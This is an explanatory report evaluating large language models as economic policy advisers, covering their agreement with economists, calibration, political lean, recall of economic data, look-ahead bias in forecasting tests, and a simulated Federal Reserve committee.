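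The difference would matter to a finance ministry. If a tax rate rises from 22% to 27%, taxpayers keep 73 cents of each extra dollar instead of 78, a fall of 6.4%. GPT-4o's elasticity implies that taxable income would shrink by 2.3% as a result, and GPT-4o mini's implies 8.2%. For a flat tax on income that starts at $100 billion, the increase would raise an extra $4.4 billion using GPT-4o's elasticity and $2.8 billion using GPT-4o mini's.

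GPT-4o's match with the published range may be partly luck. About 80% of its answers were that income would stay roughly the same, and the researchers counted the smallest fall it could choose as 6%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.94. The average of 0.364 therefore mixes many zeros with a few large responses, and it would have been different if they had counted the smallest fall as 4%. Asking a model to play a taxpayer is also different from asking it, as an adviser, what the elasticity is.

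More recent models seem to overstate how strongly households respond to money. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 LLMs' predictions with answers from six large US household surveys. In one survey, households said what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median answer was 5%, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40%.

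That belief directly affects estimates of the fiscal multiplier, because people who spend more of their extra income create more income for others. In the simplest textbook formula, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − share spent), which gives 1.05 if households spend 5% and 1.54 if they spend 35%. Real multipliers also depend on taxes, imports and interest rates. The survey answer may not be the right benchmark either, because it is a median and concerns a hypothetical windfall, while standard theory predicts that people spend most of a lasting rise in income. The models may have learned more from that theory than from evidence of how households behave.

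Some of the survey tasks involve real events, such as the 2001 tax rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments. Across the numerical policy tasks, Fable 5.1's error was about 14% smaller than that of a forecast that assumed households would not respond. A conventional machine-learning method trained on the survey data reduced the error by about 21%.

For the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the closest evidence comes from simulated economies of LLM agents in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026). Prompting the agents to reason before acting strengthened the negative correlation between the two by 0.30. With the same prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to −0.84 across related models. A correlation shows how closely the two rates move together, but a rate-setter needs to know how many jobs would be lost by lowering inflation one point.

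Models can also agree on the direction of an effect but differ widely on its size. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, an economic forecaster asked models in 2024 how a Harris administration would affect several outcomes. GPT-4o and Grok both predicted higher GDP per person, so a test of direction alone would have counted them as agreeing, but GPT-4o put the gain at $388 and Grok at $802.

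The strongest results on effect size come from forecasts of experiments. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with weaker performance on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. However, models may have already read about published experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely avoided this problem by giving models researchers' preregistered plans and scoring the forecasts against results that became public after each model's training data ended.

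GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is about 5 points. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Most of the effects were small, so the improvement is smaller than the low error suggests. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, assuming that no programme had any effect gave an error of about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for Astra.

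Five of the six models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and these models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Such a range is more useful to a minister than a prediction of only whether the effect is positive or negative, since it shows when the evidence is consistent with no effect.

Nearly all of these studies were randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a programme. No one can assign interest rates or budget deficits to countries at random, so researchers have no comparable trial results for scoring a model's beliefs about the effects of these policies.

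## How models compare with professional economists

When no trial can settle a question, governments usually ask economists. Their answers can also serve as a benchmark for a model, though a looser one than published findings. A model that agrees with most economists will repeat their mistakes, and it may be right where it disagrees with them.

In *Revealed Preferences*, an early comparison, Coupé asked ChatGPT questions from surveys of economists. ChatGPT 3.5 gave strong opinions, while GPT-4o answered more like an average economist.

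### Fifteen models and 885 propositions

The Clark Center, formerly the IGM Forum, regularly asks panels of leading academic economists whether they agree with short propositions about policy. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 answers that 179 of these economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and early 2026. They then put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. In a single prompt, they told each model to act as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, and give a confidence score from 1 to 10.

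A model scores a match when it picks the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched on 64.6% of the propositions and GPT-5.2 on 63.6%, while Grok 4.1 had the lowest rate, at 45.2%. Large misses were rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the economists' answer 96.6% of the time, but that standard is easy to meet, because a model that always answered "agree" would also be within one step whenever the economists' answer was "strongly agree" or "uncertain".

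Individual economists gave their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. This suggests that a ministry can get a reasonable first guess at the mainstream view from a model. It doesn't show that the models are better economists, because the measure favours conventional answers even when an economist has good reasons to dissent.

Scoring models and economists against published evidence would be a fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues tried this on a small scale by giving three economists ten questions from each of their EconCausal tasks. When the prompt included a related study, the economists got 70.0% right and the commercial models 68.9%. The economists did better than the models when the related study had found a different result (47.2% against 36.3%), but worse when the researchers had secretly falsified its result (23.3% against 50.3%).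 They also did worse on questions without a related study. With so few economists and questions, none of these gaps is reliable.

The models also used the five answers differently. Economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models 0.1%. Economists could also abstain, and did so 17.9% of the time. The table leaves out abstentions to make the columns comparable.

| Answer | Economists (%) | Models (%) |
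|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| Agree | 40.6 | 59.9 |
| Uncertain | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Disagree | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8 | 2.7 |

A model that never answers "strongly agree" can't match economists on any proposition where that is their most common answer. Its "agree" also tells a minister less, because it covers both claims that nearly every economist would endorse and claims that are only likely. Models also differed in how often they answered "uncertain", from about a third of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to less than 1% for Grok 4.1.

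Every model matched the economists less often on the 134 propositions about what governments should do than on the other 751. The gap ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. Answers to "should" questions depend on the weight given to each goal as well as on beliefs about cause and effect, so some of these mismatches are differences in values rather than errors.

### Where economists disagree

The models' match rates fell on propositions from after 2019. To find out whether newness was the cause, Gürdal and Torul fitted this regression to 872 propositions:

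average model error = constant + a(year) + b(spread of economists' votes) + c(percentage answering "uncertain") + remainder

The error is the distance between a model's answer and the economists' most common answer, in steps on the five-point scale. When the regression includes only the year, the error grows by 0.007 of a step annually. When the two measures of disagreement are added, the effect of the year shrinks by about three-quarters and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of c, the coefficient on the percentage of economists who are uncertain, is 0.008. If 20 percentage points more economists are uncertain, the average error is therefore 0.16 of a step larger, which is more than the increase over two decades in the year-only regression.

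An official should therefore worry more about whether economists dispute a question than about whether it is new. However, part of this result comes from the scoring. If 36% of economists agree, 34% are uncertain and 30% disagree, the scoring treats "agree" as the correct answer, though a sensible adviser could easily choose another. The regression with both measures of disagreement also explains less than a tenth of the variation in error, so an AI model can still be far off on a question that economists consider settled.

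Asking several models is a weak safeguard because they tend to give the same answers. Two models agreed 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one (69.2% against 70.8%). The models' narrower range of answers inflates their agreement rates somewhat, but their answers are also more strongly correlated than the economists' (0.65 against 0.37). On the most contested third of propositions, two models still agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for two economists.

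### Before and after the training cut-off

If a model mostly repeats what it has read about a debate, its errors should rise abruptly for propositions published after its training data ends. Gürdal and Torul tested for this in two older models with long records after their training cut-offs. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the errors before the cut-off date and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that date.

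Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 of a step. If there were no real change, a jump that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's estimated change was −0.053, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gemini's result suggests that it relied on remembered debates. Haiku's result is consistent with it performing equally well on unfamiliar debates, but as Gürdal and Torul note, failing to detect a jump doesn't prove there was none.

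They present the contrast as a difference between model families, but one old model from each family is too little evidence for that conclusion. The questions may also have become harder around Gemini's cut-off date. A ministry choosing between current Google and Anthropic models can learn little from this test.

### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an adviser says it is and how often it is right. Gürdal and Torul grouped answers by stated confidence, treated a score of 8 as 80%, and calculated:

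calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |confidence − match rate|

Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 80% confidence and matches the economists on 70% of those. It gives the other 40% with 60% confidence and matches on 55%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

| Adviser | Average confidence (%) | Match rate (%) | Calibration error (points) | Confidence minus match rate (points) |
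|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8 | 52.4 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4 | 61.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 56.8 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, but only GPT-5.2 was less overconfident than the economists on the simpler measure in the last column. The results differ because the economists' average confidence was about right, but the most certain ones often held minority views. The test scores a confident dissenter as badly calibrated even if later evidence supports the dissent, so it favors models that stay close to the majority.

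The models' good averages come mainly from settled questions. On contested questions, especially in finance and macroeconomics, match rates fell sharply while stated confidence stayed high. That is a serious weakness in an adviser on fiscal or monetary policy, where officials most need to know which questions divide economists.

Some models' confidence scores are still useful for deciding which answers to check. On the most contested third of propositions, one extra point of confidence was associated with a match rate 16.5 percentage points higher for Grok 4 and 7.1 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the difference was less than half a percentage point, so their scores were almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

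### Rating the IMF's country reports

Advisers also have to judge other people's analysis. The IMF publishes a staff report on most member countries, usually every year, and its economists have reviewed how well these reports connect the financial system with the rest of the economy. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave several of OpenAI's GPT models 543 reports from 2016 to 2024, excluding the two pandemic years, and the same questionnaire the economists had filled in. It has 40 yes/no questions and ratings from 1 to 4 for the analysis of these connections, the assessment of risks, and the policy advice that follows.

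A model's rating of a report counts as accurate if it and the economists' rating are both at least 3 or both below 3. On the 2024 reports, accuracy was 75% for o1, 72% for GPT-5, 71% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for GPT-4o. Only 0–5% of ratings matched exactly, because ratings could vary by tenths of a point. On the yes/no questions, the three newer models gave the economists' answer 76–81% of the time.

The published results imply that the economists gave about 54% of the 2024 reports a high rating (at least 3), so a reviewer who rated every report highly would have been about 54% accurate, not far below GPT-4o. For 2019, they imply that only about 19% of reports earned a high rating. GPT-5's accuracy on the 2019 reports was 34%, and the economists agreed with only 22% of its high ratings. The newer models may therefore have done better on the 2024 reports partly because the reports had improved.

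The models' ratings were higher than the economists' and usually less spread out. The newer models seldom gave the top marks, but they gave far fewer low marks than the economists did. The economists rated reports on emerging markets 0.49 points below those on advanced economies, and reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below. GPT-5's gaps were 0.19 and 0.41 points. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with gaps about as wide as the economists'. A finance ministry that asked GPT-5 to find the weak analyses in a set of policy papers would probably miss many of them.

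Ganum and Atashbar suggest that post-training may discourage criticism, or that a model may give a report credit for mentioning a risk without checking how well the report analyses it. They add that economists may grade on a curve or know things about a country that its report leaves out. In those cases, a gap in ratings isn't necessarily the model's mistake. Because the study covers only OpenAI's models, it can't show whether other developers' models are equally generous.

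On the yes/no questions, the models' confidence was closer to their performance than it was in the survey of economic opinion. For 2024, o1 was about 81% confident and matched the economists 81% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was 86% confident and matched them 76% of the time.

### Agreement with market-oriented economists

American economists sometimes divide their profession into "freshwater" economists, who tend to trust markets, and "saltwater" economists, who see more need for government action. The names refer to universities near the Great Lakes and on the coasts. Gürdal and Torul classified panellists by employer, with Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They then estimated, for each model:

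match with an economist = question effect + a(Nobel laureate) + b(saltwater) + c(freshwater) + error

The match is 1 if the model and that economist gave the same answer and 0 otherwise. With the question effect, the regression compares economists who answered the same proposition. The baseline for both b and c is economists at all other institutions.

| Model | Freshwater (points) | Saltwater (points) | Difference |
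|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 | 1.93 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 | −0.09 |

Gürdal and Torul stress that the freshwater figure is statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, which means only that these models agree more with economists at Chicago and Hoover than with those outside both camps. A market lean would show up in the difference between the two columns, which favours the freshwater economists for only ten models. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model in the table whose difference is more than twice its standard error.

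Even that difference may not be ideological. Models almost never answer "strongly agree", so they match less often with any economist who uses that answer freely. If saltwater economists use it more, the regression will show a freshwater lean regardless of the models' views on markets. An economist's employer is also a crude guide to their opinions. For eight of the 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the panellist with the most similar votes was Raj Chetty, who works at Harvard.

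A geographical lean may matter more to some governments. All 15 models agreed more often with the American panel than with the European one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 3.2 percentage points.

### Inferring votes from the models' reasoning

Gürdal and Torul suspected that post-training makes models hide strong views, so they also inferred a vote from each model's written reasoning. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications for every proposition, one for each possible answer. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, then compared the tested model's reasoning with the five samples. A formula converted the similarities into probabilities:

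probability of an answer = exp(similarity to its sample ÷ 0.01) ÷ sum of the same term for all five samples

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If the reasoning has a similarity of 0.80 to the "agree" sample and 0.81 to the "strongly agree" sample, "strongly agree" gets 2.7 times the probability of "agree".

On this measure, "strongly agree" had an average probability of 22.3% based on the models' reasoning, although the models chose it in only 0.1% of votes. Gürdal and Torul interpret this gap as a sign that the models have convictions that don't appear in their votes. The gap could also come from measurement noise, because one or two sentences in favour of "agree" may look much like a case for "strongly agree". The inferred votes matched the economists' most common answer only 28.5–38.3% of the time, far less often than the actual votes did. Applying the method to people whose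 votes are known would show how much of the gap is noise.

Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the method is also partly circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the samples and was one of the models tested. Its inferred votes were closer to its actual votes than any other model's were, as one would expect if the samples favoured it. The circularity doesn't affect the match rates or the freshwater regression, which use only the actual votes.

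The same model then wrote justifications in the manner of Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. The simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart on 346 propositions. On these, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu, a lean towards intervention that is the opposite of the freshwater result. But these are Claude's simulations, and the economists themselves might have answered differently.

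### Which way the models lean

The studies of political direction appear to contradict one another, but they measure different things and use different benchmarks.

| Study | What it measures | Benchmark | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Weight given to stated outcomes | None outside the scenarios | Five, now several generations old | Left |
| Lee and colleagues | Errors about the effects of policies | Published findings | 20, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Towards intervention in 17 |
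| Gürdal and Torul, votes | Identical answers | Individual economists | 15, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Slightly towards the market in ten |
| Gürdal and Torul, reasoning | Similarity of arguments | Economists simulated by Claude | The same 15 | Towards intervention in 14 |

An adviser can lean left when weighting goals and still lean toward the market when voting on policies. For example, an adviser who cares more about unemployment than about inflation may still believe that cutting payroll taxes creates more jobs than public works do.

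The findings on causal errors and votes are harder to reconcile, since most of the panel's propositions are also about facts or effects. But they could both be true, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (a pure market view) to 10 (a strongly interventionist one), with freshwater economists at 3, the published evidence at 4 and saltwater economists at 8. A model at 5 would be closer to the freshwater economists than to the saltwater economists, but more interventionist than the evidence supports.

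Both studies report separate results for two of the models, and those results are consistent. GPT-5.2, which was more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, showed no freshwater lean in its votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was about equally accurate either way, had the largest freshwater lean in the table of votes. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but their results suggest that some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing averages over different groups of models.

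The models' votes lean slightly freshwater, but their inferred reasoning leans the opposite way. These results conflict because they come from the same models answering the same propositions. Neither is strong enough to rule out the other. The lean in the votes may reflect how economists use the answer options, and the lean in the reasoning rests on samples and imitations that one of the tested models wrote.

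Studies also disagree about the trend. Lee and colleagues found less of an interventionist lean in newer models, but *POW* (2025), which placed models on a map of economic and social opinions, found that most developers' later models were further left. Both findings could be right, since a model may become more accurate about the effects of a minimum wage while still expressing support for one. The open models tested in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* also expressed left-leaning views, favouring a larger welfare state and opposing free-market economic policy.

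The evidence for a left lean is therefore strongest in models' stated preferences. There is good evidence that the causal errors of many of the models tested lean towards intervention, but this lean is nearly absent in some of the newest models. The evidence is weakest for the market lean in votes. A minister can't correct for these leans by adjusting every recommendation from an AI adviser in the same way, because a model's stated preferences and its causal claims may lean in different directions.

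A joint test would give current models and a panel of economists the same policy proposals, all with effects that researchers have already measured. Before seeing any responses, the testers would label each possible answer as favouring the market or intervention. The models and the economists would then predict each policy's effects, choose between stated outcomes, and make a recommendation. If the models' predictions favoured intervention more than the evidence does but less than the economists' predictions do, the findings on causal errors and votes would both hold. If they favoured intervention more than both, the freshwater result would probably be an artefact. The testers could then give each model the economists' predictions and ask for its recommendation again. Any systematic difference that remained would suggest that the models and the economists weigh goals differently, rather than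 that they disagree about what the policies do.

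## What models assume when they forecast and simulate rate decisions

An adviser that recommends an interest rate starts from a baseline view of the economy. In the choice experiments, researchers wrote much of that view into the prompt, and in the causal tests they asked mostly about finished studies. When a model forecasts, it has to supply the baseline itself. Comparing its forecasts with what happened can be misleading, because the model has often already read about the test period.

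### Which prices move a model's view of inflation

The Bank of England regularly asks a sample of the public how much prices have risen over the past year. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each prompt, they described a real respondent by age, income, housing, region and similar details, and told the model to pretend to be that person. They also listed recent price rises, which for February 2023 were 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model's training data ended in September 2021 and so could not have covered this surge.

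The model put inflation at 10.8% on average, compared with 8.6% among survey respondents and an official figure of 9.2%. When the researchers left out the price information, the model's average fell to 3.2%.

They then varied one group of prices at a time. If a group makes up 10% of household spending, an extra percentage point of inflation in that group should add about 0.1 points to overall inflation.

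| Prices | Share of spending | Rise in the model's answer per extra point | Response relative to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 | 4.0 times |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 | 3.6 times |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.0 times |

The last row, which looks accurate, applies only when those other prices are rising by more than about 2% a year. Below that rate, the model hardly responded to them, for no apparent reason. Food and restaurants accounted for 6.2 points of its answer for February 2023, and everything else for 1.8. Multiplying each category's price rise by its share of spending gives true contributions of about 2.4 and 3.9 points.

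People overreact to food prices too. In surveys from before the surge, an extra point of food and restaurant inflation went with a rise of about 0.3 points in the public's average answer, so the model's overreaction was a stronger version of the human one. This may be because it was prompted to imitate a household. If the same pattern appeared in advice to a central bank, a rise in food prices after a bad harvest would look like general inflation and strengthen the case for raising rates.

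The model also differed from the people it was imitating in other ways. With other characteristics held equal, respondents aged 55–64 put inflation five percentage points higher than those aged 16–24, while the model's answers were 0.4 points lower for the older group. Official estimates of the inflation each group experienced are closer to the model's answers. Its long-range expectations were less sensible, averaging 5.4% inflation five years ahead, compared with 3.9% among respondents. An adviser who expects a surge in inflation to last five years has reason to recommend much tighter policy.

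GPT-3.5 is now many generations old, and the researchers chose it for its early cut-off, not its quality, so its sensitivity to food prices doesn't show how a current model would respond. Anesti and colleagues also found that, across newer OpenAI models given no price information, the average answer rose by about three percentage points for each later year of release, even among models with the same stated cut-off. They suspect that post-training had introduced later experience. The published prompt doesn't give a date, so a model released in 2023 may have described the inflation of its own time. The same answer would have been badly out of date a year or two later, when inflation had fallen.

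### What models remember of economic data

A model given no figures in its prompt has to rely on memory. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested how accurately Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall economic data without internet access. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for annualized quarterly GDP growth. It tracked recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

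For most of the indicators, errors roughly doubled as the tested months approached April 2024, when the training data ended, probably partly because fewer people had written about those months by then. The model's recall was therefore less accurate for the most recent months, which policymakers most need to know about.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and later revise it. When the researchers asked for the first estimate, the model's answers blended the two:

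answer ≈ 0.66 × first estimate + 0.34 × revised estimate

If the first estimate was 1% and the revised figure is 3%, a model's recalled figure, which mixes the two, would be about 1.7%, though officials at the time saw only the 1%. Orphanides's account of the 1970s depends on this kind of difference between initial and revised data. A model that simulated those decisions from memory would partly use figures that did not yet exist.

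The researchers also asked the model to imagine that it was 5pm on a particular day and to name the latest month for which figures were available. They did this ten times for each of 13 indicators and each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figures had not yet been released. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the errors fell on different days for different indicators.

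Many of these mistakes were small. In early January 2015, the model placed the December jobs report about a week too early, because that report came out unusually late. It more often missed reports that had already been published. A prompt telling the model to be less cautious made it more accurate on construction spending but less accurate on inflation. A ministry can avoid many of these mistakes by supplying current figures, but that doesn't help researchers who want to know how the model would have performed in the past.

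### Why a good record on past data can mislead

Look-ahead bias is the error of judging a forecaster on events whose outcome it has already seen. Suppose an official tells a model that it is June 2007 and asks for the US unemployment rate in October 2009. The rate in June 2007 was 4.6%, and a sensible forecaster might have said 5%. The actual rate turned out to be 10%, so that forecaster would have missed by five points. A model trained on histories of the financial crisis may mix its own forecast with what it remembers:

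answer = (1 − m) × own forecast + m × actual outcome

The share of the model's answer that comes from memory of the outcome is m. If the outcome was 10%, the model's own forecast is 5% and m is 0.6, the model answers 8% and misses by two points. It would beat a forecaster who said 7% without knowing the outcome. But nobody has written about the outcome of the next crisis, so m will be zero, and if the model's own forecast is equally far off, it will miss by the full five points.

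Researchers often try to stop a model from using knowledge of later events by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, checked whether that instruction works. They gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation from a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they gave it the same figures but said it was February 2030. Both prompts told the model not to use any knowledge from after a cut-off three years before the true date. If the model obeyed, the stated date should make no difference.

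The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, on three Chinese open-weight models: Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed it, with especially large gaps around the 2007–09 crisis and the pandemic.

The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models mostly read them as the start of a recession when given the true date, but treated rising inflation as the greater risk when the date was changed to 2030. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often sounded like ordinary reasoning from the figures, so a reader who saw only those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that the date had influenced them.

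In a second version of the test, the cut-off was the forecast date itself, and the models failed that too. In one answer supposedly written in August 2008, Qwen3 cited a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 to justify its inflation forecast.

A model can fail the test without look-ahead bias if it responds to the date for some other reason. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for instance, varied with the month in the prompt. To check for this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates, up to 2035. The differences were usually much smaller than those between forecasts for the true date and for 2030.

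They also describe a subtler problem, which they call context bias. Even a model with no information from after August 2008 may have a great deal about that summer, including speeches, bank losses and market sentiment. It will have no such background for the months after its own training ends, so its scores on past periods will still overstate how well it can forecast.

Scores contaminated in this way may not look suspicious. When Crane and colleagues told Claude to forecast as if it had only the information available at the time, it did about as well as professional forecasters or somewhat better. They suggest that the model used knowledge of later events but recalled it too vaguely to be implausibly accurate, so the two faults partly offset each other.

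Even a clean score would measure only the forecast's accuracy, and a forecast can be roughly right for the wrong reasons. In the Bank of England's test, GPT-3.5 came within 1.6 points of official inflation even though it more than doubled the true contribution of food and restaurants, because it also understated the contribution of other prices, which offset most of that error. If food prices had been stable and other prices had surged, it would have underestimated inflation.

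### Forecasting figures that nobody has seen

Forecasts made before the outcome data exist avoid look-ahead bias. The Czech National Bank has compared a machine's forecasts with its economists' in this way since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), which reports a speech by the bank's governor. The machine and the economists estimate GDP growth for the current quarter on the same day and from the same data, which include weekly series such as electricity use and truck traffic. The economists combine all the bank's models with their own judgement. The machine is a single random forest of 1,000 simple models, a method related to the ECB's forecasting tool.

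The machine's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21. With no more than about 15 quarters of results, that gap is too small to show which is better. Estimating the current quarter is also much easier than forecasting next year. Still, neither could have known the answers, which makes this a fairer test than most of those LLMs have faced. The governor expects the machine to overtake the economists soon.

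The random forest also has a narrower task than an adviser. It only forecasts, so it needs no goal weights to decide whether faster growth would be worth higher inflation, and the bank can judge it almost entirely by its average error. An LLM could forecast as accurately and still give advice that conflicts with the bank's mandate.

The Czech National Bank (CNB) has also tested LLMs on inflation. In *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, the prompt for each quarter from early 2019 to late 2024 told the model to assume that it was at that date, with no access to later information. The Bank of Russia's results suggest that such an instruction often fails. Even so, the CNB concluded that LLMs could not yet replace its traditional methods, as Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool* reports. Look-ahead bias would have made the models seem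 more accurate, so this unfavourable conclusion is more believable than a favourable one would have been. The CNB's researchers have since built a specialised forest model for inflation too, which beats conventional linear methods in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026).

### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

A rate decision depends on a baseline, the weight given to each goal, and beliefs about cause and effect, and committee members argue about all three. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulate that process for the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). OpenAI's GPT-4o plays each of the 12 voting members. For each one, it receives a description based on the member's biography, speeches and known policy leanings, along with economic data, news and regional reports.

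Each simulated member privately recommends a rate and states a confidence level. The members then discuss the economy in one round and interest rates in another. The chair proposes a rate, and the others support it or dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

Confidence determines how easily a member changes position. The simulation turns a confidence level c into a margin of uncertainty, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

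uncertainty = 25 × (1 − c) ÷ c

A simulated member who is 80% confident has an uncertainty of 6.25 basis points, and one who is 50% confident has 25. Suppose both prefer 3.50% and hear an argument for 3.75%, which they treat as a signal with an uncertainty of 25 basis points. The more confident member moves by 1.5 basis points and the other by 12.5 under the standard rule for combining uncertain information. Overconfidence would therefore make a simulated member harder to persuade, and it was common when models answered economists' survey questions.

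A second track starts from the same private opinions but replaces the conversation with a mathematical voting model, which the researchers run 10,000 times. The difference between the two tracks' results measures the effect of discussion.

An earlier draft, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), applied both tracks to the July 2025 meeting, when the Fed's target range was 4.25–4.50%. One scenario added political pressure for lower rates, and another combined that pressure with a downward revision to the jobs data.

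| Scenario | Average rate after discussion (%) | Discussed meetings with dissent (%) | Average rate in voting model (%) | Voting-model meetings with dissent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.42 | 0 | 4.38 | 0 |
| Political pressure | 4.38 | 88 | 4.39 | 61 |
| Pressure and weaker jobs data | 4.30 | 74 | 4.32 | 62 |

The average always stayed inside the existing range, so the scenarios affected disagreement among the members more than the rate itself. The researchers had built in much of this effect by lowering the chair's proposal, reducing the chair's influence, and making it easier for members who wanted cuts to dissent. They also named Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, as the most likely next chair and gave him a career motive to favour lower rates. The simulated Waller then cast nearly all the dissenting votes.

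At the real meeting, the committee kept its rate unchanged, but Waller and another governor, Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut. The baseline simulation had predicted a unanimous vote. The pressure scenario came closer, but that doesn't show that career motives explain Waller's vote, since he may have thought the economy needed lower rates.

### How far to trust the simulation

The July 2026 version drops these scenarios and tests the simulation on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Its average error is 8.3 basis points, compared with 12.6 for a forecast of no change at every meeting. At the 74 meetings where the Fed did change its rate, the simulation's average error is 12.8 basis points, compared with 37.0 for the no-change forecast.

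GPT-4o could state the outcome of 97.2% of these meetings from memory. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that memory doesn't explain the results, because the average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the model's training cut-off and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after it. But the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed cut rates at six of them, by 1.75 percentage points in total, and left rates unchanged at the other 16. By a rough calculation, always forecasting no change would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points for the later meetings, lower than the simulation's, and about 13.1 for the earlier ones. The simulation therefore beat a no-change forecast on average error only for meetings that the model may have read about.

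This does not prove that the simulation relies on memory. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome GPT-4o could recall, which is hard to explain if it was just repeating what it remembered. A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when rates rarely move. A fake date test on the same meetings would be more informative than comparing errors before and after the cut-off.

The first two real forecasts were wrong. In April 2026, the researchers recorded predictions of a rate cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the simulation gets both decisions right, but only in hindsight. The researchers planned to file each forecast several days in advance, starting with the July 2026 meeting.

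In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, ECB economist Fédéric Holm-Hadulla (2026) raised further problems with a version from earlier in 2026. The main test resets the simulation to the actual interest rate before every meeting, and he notes that accuracy was much lower in an unconditional test. In that version, the simulation with discussion had a 29% smaller error than the voting model. By July the voting model was slightly ahead, with an error of 7.5 basis points, so there is no reliable evidence that discussion improves the forecasts.

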